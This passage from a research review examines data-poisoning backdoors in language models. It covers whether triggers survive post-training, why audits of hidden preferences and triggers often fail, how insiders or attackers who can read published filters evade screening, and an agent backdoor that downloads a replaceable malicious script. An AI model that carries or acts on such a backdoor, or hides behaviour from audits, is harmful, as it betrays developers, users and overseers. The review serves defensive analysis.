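Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German in response to strings that resembled the trigger. These false activations quickly became rare, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. Souly and colleagues point out that this helps an attacker whose poison comes early in training, because a tester is less likely to set off the backdoor by accident.

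A short round of simulated safety training worked much better. The researchers trained the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, and after 250 training steps the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had poisoned during fine-tuning, about 100 examples of the same kind brought the success rate below 30%.

This test favoured the defender because the training data targeted the exact behaviour the attacker wanted. A real developer may not know that anyone has taught the model to switch languages. Hu and colleagues cite the study as evidence that backdoors survive post-training, but its results suggest that they do not. However, Souly and colleagues say they did not test realistic post-training.

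### Does ordinary post-training remove it?

The first tests on models poisoned in pre-training gave mixed results. Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained their poisoned models with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and then with direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The gibberish backdoor survived, with some models producing gibberish on up to 100% of prompts that contained the trigger. The jailbreaking backdoor did not survive, although the trigger still made the largest model respond to harmful requests with incoherent text instead of useful answers.

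Earlier that year, Hubinger and colleagues had found that backdoors could survive safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that these backdoors persisted through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses inputs meant to provoke unsafe behaviour. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more accurately, so the model looked safer than it was. Souly and colleagues add that the backdoors were most persistent in larger models, and that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the safety methods.

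Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors by fine-tuning an already trained model on a large amount of malicious data. Zhang and colleagues question whether this realistically simulates poisoned web text, and their jailbreaking result is a reason to doubt that it does.

The newest evidence is less reassuring. Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pre-training data, then trained the model with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The table shows how often their 4B agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 tries when prose poison made up 0.1% of the corpus.

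| Trigger | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Odd punctuation | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

The backdoor became visible only after the first stage of post-training. Before that, the model rarely ran the command, because it hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test. A developer who tested the model straight after pre-training might have concluded that it had no backdoor.

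These results make sense if a backdoor disappears mainly when later training contradicts the behaviour it causes. Safety training directly opposes jailbreaking, and the simulated safety training opposed switching to German. Ordinary post-training contains nothing about answering in gibberish when a particular string appears, or about a command that contacts one particular server. Hubinger and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation neatly, possibly because their poisoning was much heavier. Nor does belief manipulation, since the brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted faded during instruction tuning on unrelated data.

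Hu and colleagues did not include a midtraining stage like Olmo 3's, and they say its effect on poison is unknown.

### Can an audit find what is left?

An audit is a deliberate search for hidden behaviour in a finished model. Ordinary performance tests are a poor substitute. On clean command-line tasks, Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4B models got the first token of the command right 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06% of responses, and even at that rate an auditor would need about 1,700 responses to expect one example.

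Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on fine-tuned models with hidden preferences:

- Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the suspect model over several turns and another judges the conversation.
- Pre-fill audits, which start the model's answer with words such as "My loyalty is to" and let it continue.
- Direct questions, such as asking the model about its favourite thing.

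Petri gave the poisoned models scores close to a clean model's, and pre-fill audits gave mixed results. Direct questions always caught a preference that had no trigger, but they also flagged a clean model 30% of the time.

That false-positive rate makes a single flag weak evidence. If a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is poisoned, one flag raises that chance to about 3%. Five flags in five audits would raise it to about 80% if the audits' errors were independent, but repeated audits of the same model probably have similar errors. The developer could instead compare the model's flag rate with that of a model known to be clean, if one exists.

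Pre-fill audits and direct questions did much worse on the models with the Reagan trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger has to find it among an enormous number of possible inputs. The direct questions happened to ask about preferences, which the poison affected, so they would be less useful for finding a backdoor that runs a command.

Forethought suggests a way to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. The developer would plant ten backdoors with known triggers, train the model to ignore them, and hope that it also learned to ignore the unknown one. Another option is to train the model so that a master password overrides the ten known triggers, then include that password in every conversation. Forethought lists both as open research questions and has no results for either.

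### What late discovery costs

The developer learns more at each stage, but acting on that knowledge becomes more expensive. Removing a document before training costs almost nothing. Draganov and colleagues note that filtering the data first can avoid an expensive training run. If the developer finds the document only after training, removing its influence may mean repeating much of the run.

Suppose a developer trains a 13B model and then finds 250 gibberish documents spread evenly through the corpus. Attacks with 100 documents failed in every run by Souly and colleagues, so the developer could go back to a checkpoint from when the model had seen about 100, remove the other 150, and resume training. That checkpoint is 40% of the way through pre-training, so the developer would have to repeat the other 60% and all of post-training. With 10,000 poisoned documents, the model would have seen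 100 after 1% of pre-training, and the developer would have to repeat almost everything.

A developer who has already released the model's weights can correct the next version but can't recall every copy of this one. The developer may also hesitate to repeat an expensive training run because of an uncertain audit result. Inspecting the model is less valuable if the developer can't afford to act on the findings.

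### When the attacker gets another move

Developers often run the same filters on one crawl after another, and some publish them. An attacker who reads the published filters before posting effectively moves second, even though the crawl happens later. To gain from moving second, a developer has to change the filters after collecting the text or keep them secret.

An outside attacker can also try again. If the corpus is public, they can search it to see which poisoned pages got in, and if the model is public, they can test the trigger. They can use what they learn to poison the next corpus, although the wait may be long. The users of Fawkes were in a weaker position, because they couldn't see the company's model and their old pictures could still be used to identify them.

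Repeated attempts can outweigh several good defences. Suppose that screening, clean training and an audit each stop half of all attacks, and that they work independently. One attack then gets past all three 12.5% of the time. Ten independent attacks have a 74% chance that at least one gets through:

$$1 - (1 - 0.5^3)^{10} \approx 0.74$$

The true figure would be lower if the ten attacks were similar, because similar attacks tend to succeed or fail together.

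A backdoor also lets the attacker act after the model is finished. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues observe that when an attacker can change the inputs to a finished model, the order favours the attacker, because the defender has already committed to a defence. A backdoor attacker fixes the poisoned documents early but can often choose later when and where to use the trigger. In the attack by Hu and colleagues, the model learns only where to download a script, and the attacker can replace that script even after the developer has released the model. Inspecting the model's training data or behaviour therefore cannot show what the script will do later.

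The defender can respond later still, by checking each of an agent's actions before the agent takes it. Hu and colleagues recommend running agents with few permissions in an isolated environment and requiring approval for risky commands. They consider this more practical than trying to guarantee clean data, because every version of their trigger has to lead to the same kind of command. These checks wouldn't help against a planted belief, because the resulting answer looks ordinary.

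Insiders can avoid the disadvantage of moving first. An employee who knows how the company filters its data or audits its models can keep revising an attack until it passes. One who can replace the model after the audit doesn't need to poison the data. Forethought expects defenders to have a strong advantage under the strictest security it describes, which includes tamper-proof tracking of all training data, but it has not tested this.

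### Which side the order favours

Anthropic's description fits best when an outsider has published poison of a kind that researchers later learn to recognise, and the developer finds it before training. The attacker can't change the stored pages, and the developer can search them repeatedly and remove the poisoned ones with little effort. Moving second also helps the developer when the attacker wants a behaviour that the developer would train against anyway, such as answering harmful requests.

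Moving after the attacker helps the developer little when the poison looks like ordinary text and its effect depends on an unknown trigger, because the developer can then learn little from inspecting the corpus or the model. This was the case in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, where informed screens missed nearly all of the poison and audits worked poorly once the behaviour had a trigger. The attacker gains the advantage when the filters are public and fixed, when the attacker can learn from earlier attempts, or when an insider can act after the last check.

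A developer can influence some of these conditions. Keeping the raw text makes later screening possible, and choosing the final screen only after the crawl leaves attackers without a fixed screen to evade. Saving regular checkpoints reduces the work of responding to a late discovery, though not by much if the attacker has placed thousands of documents.
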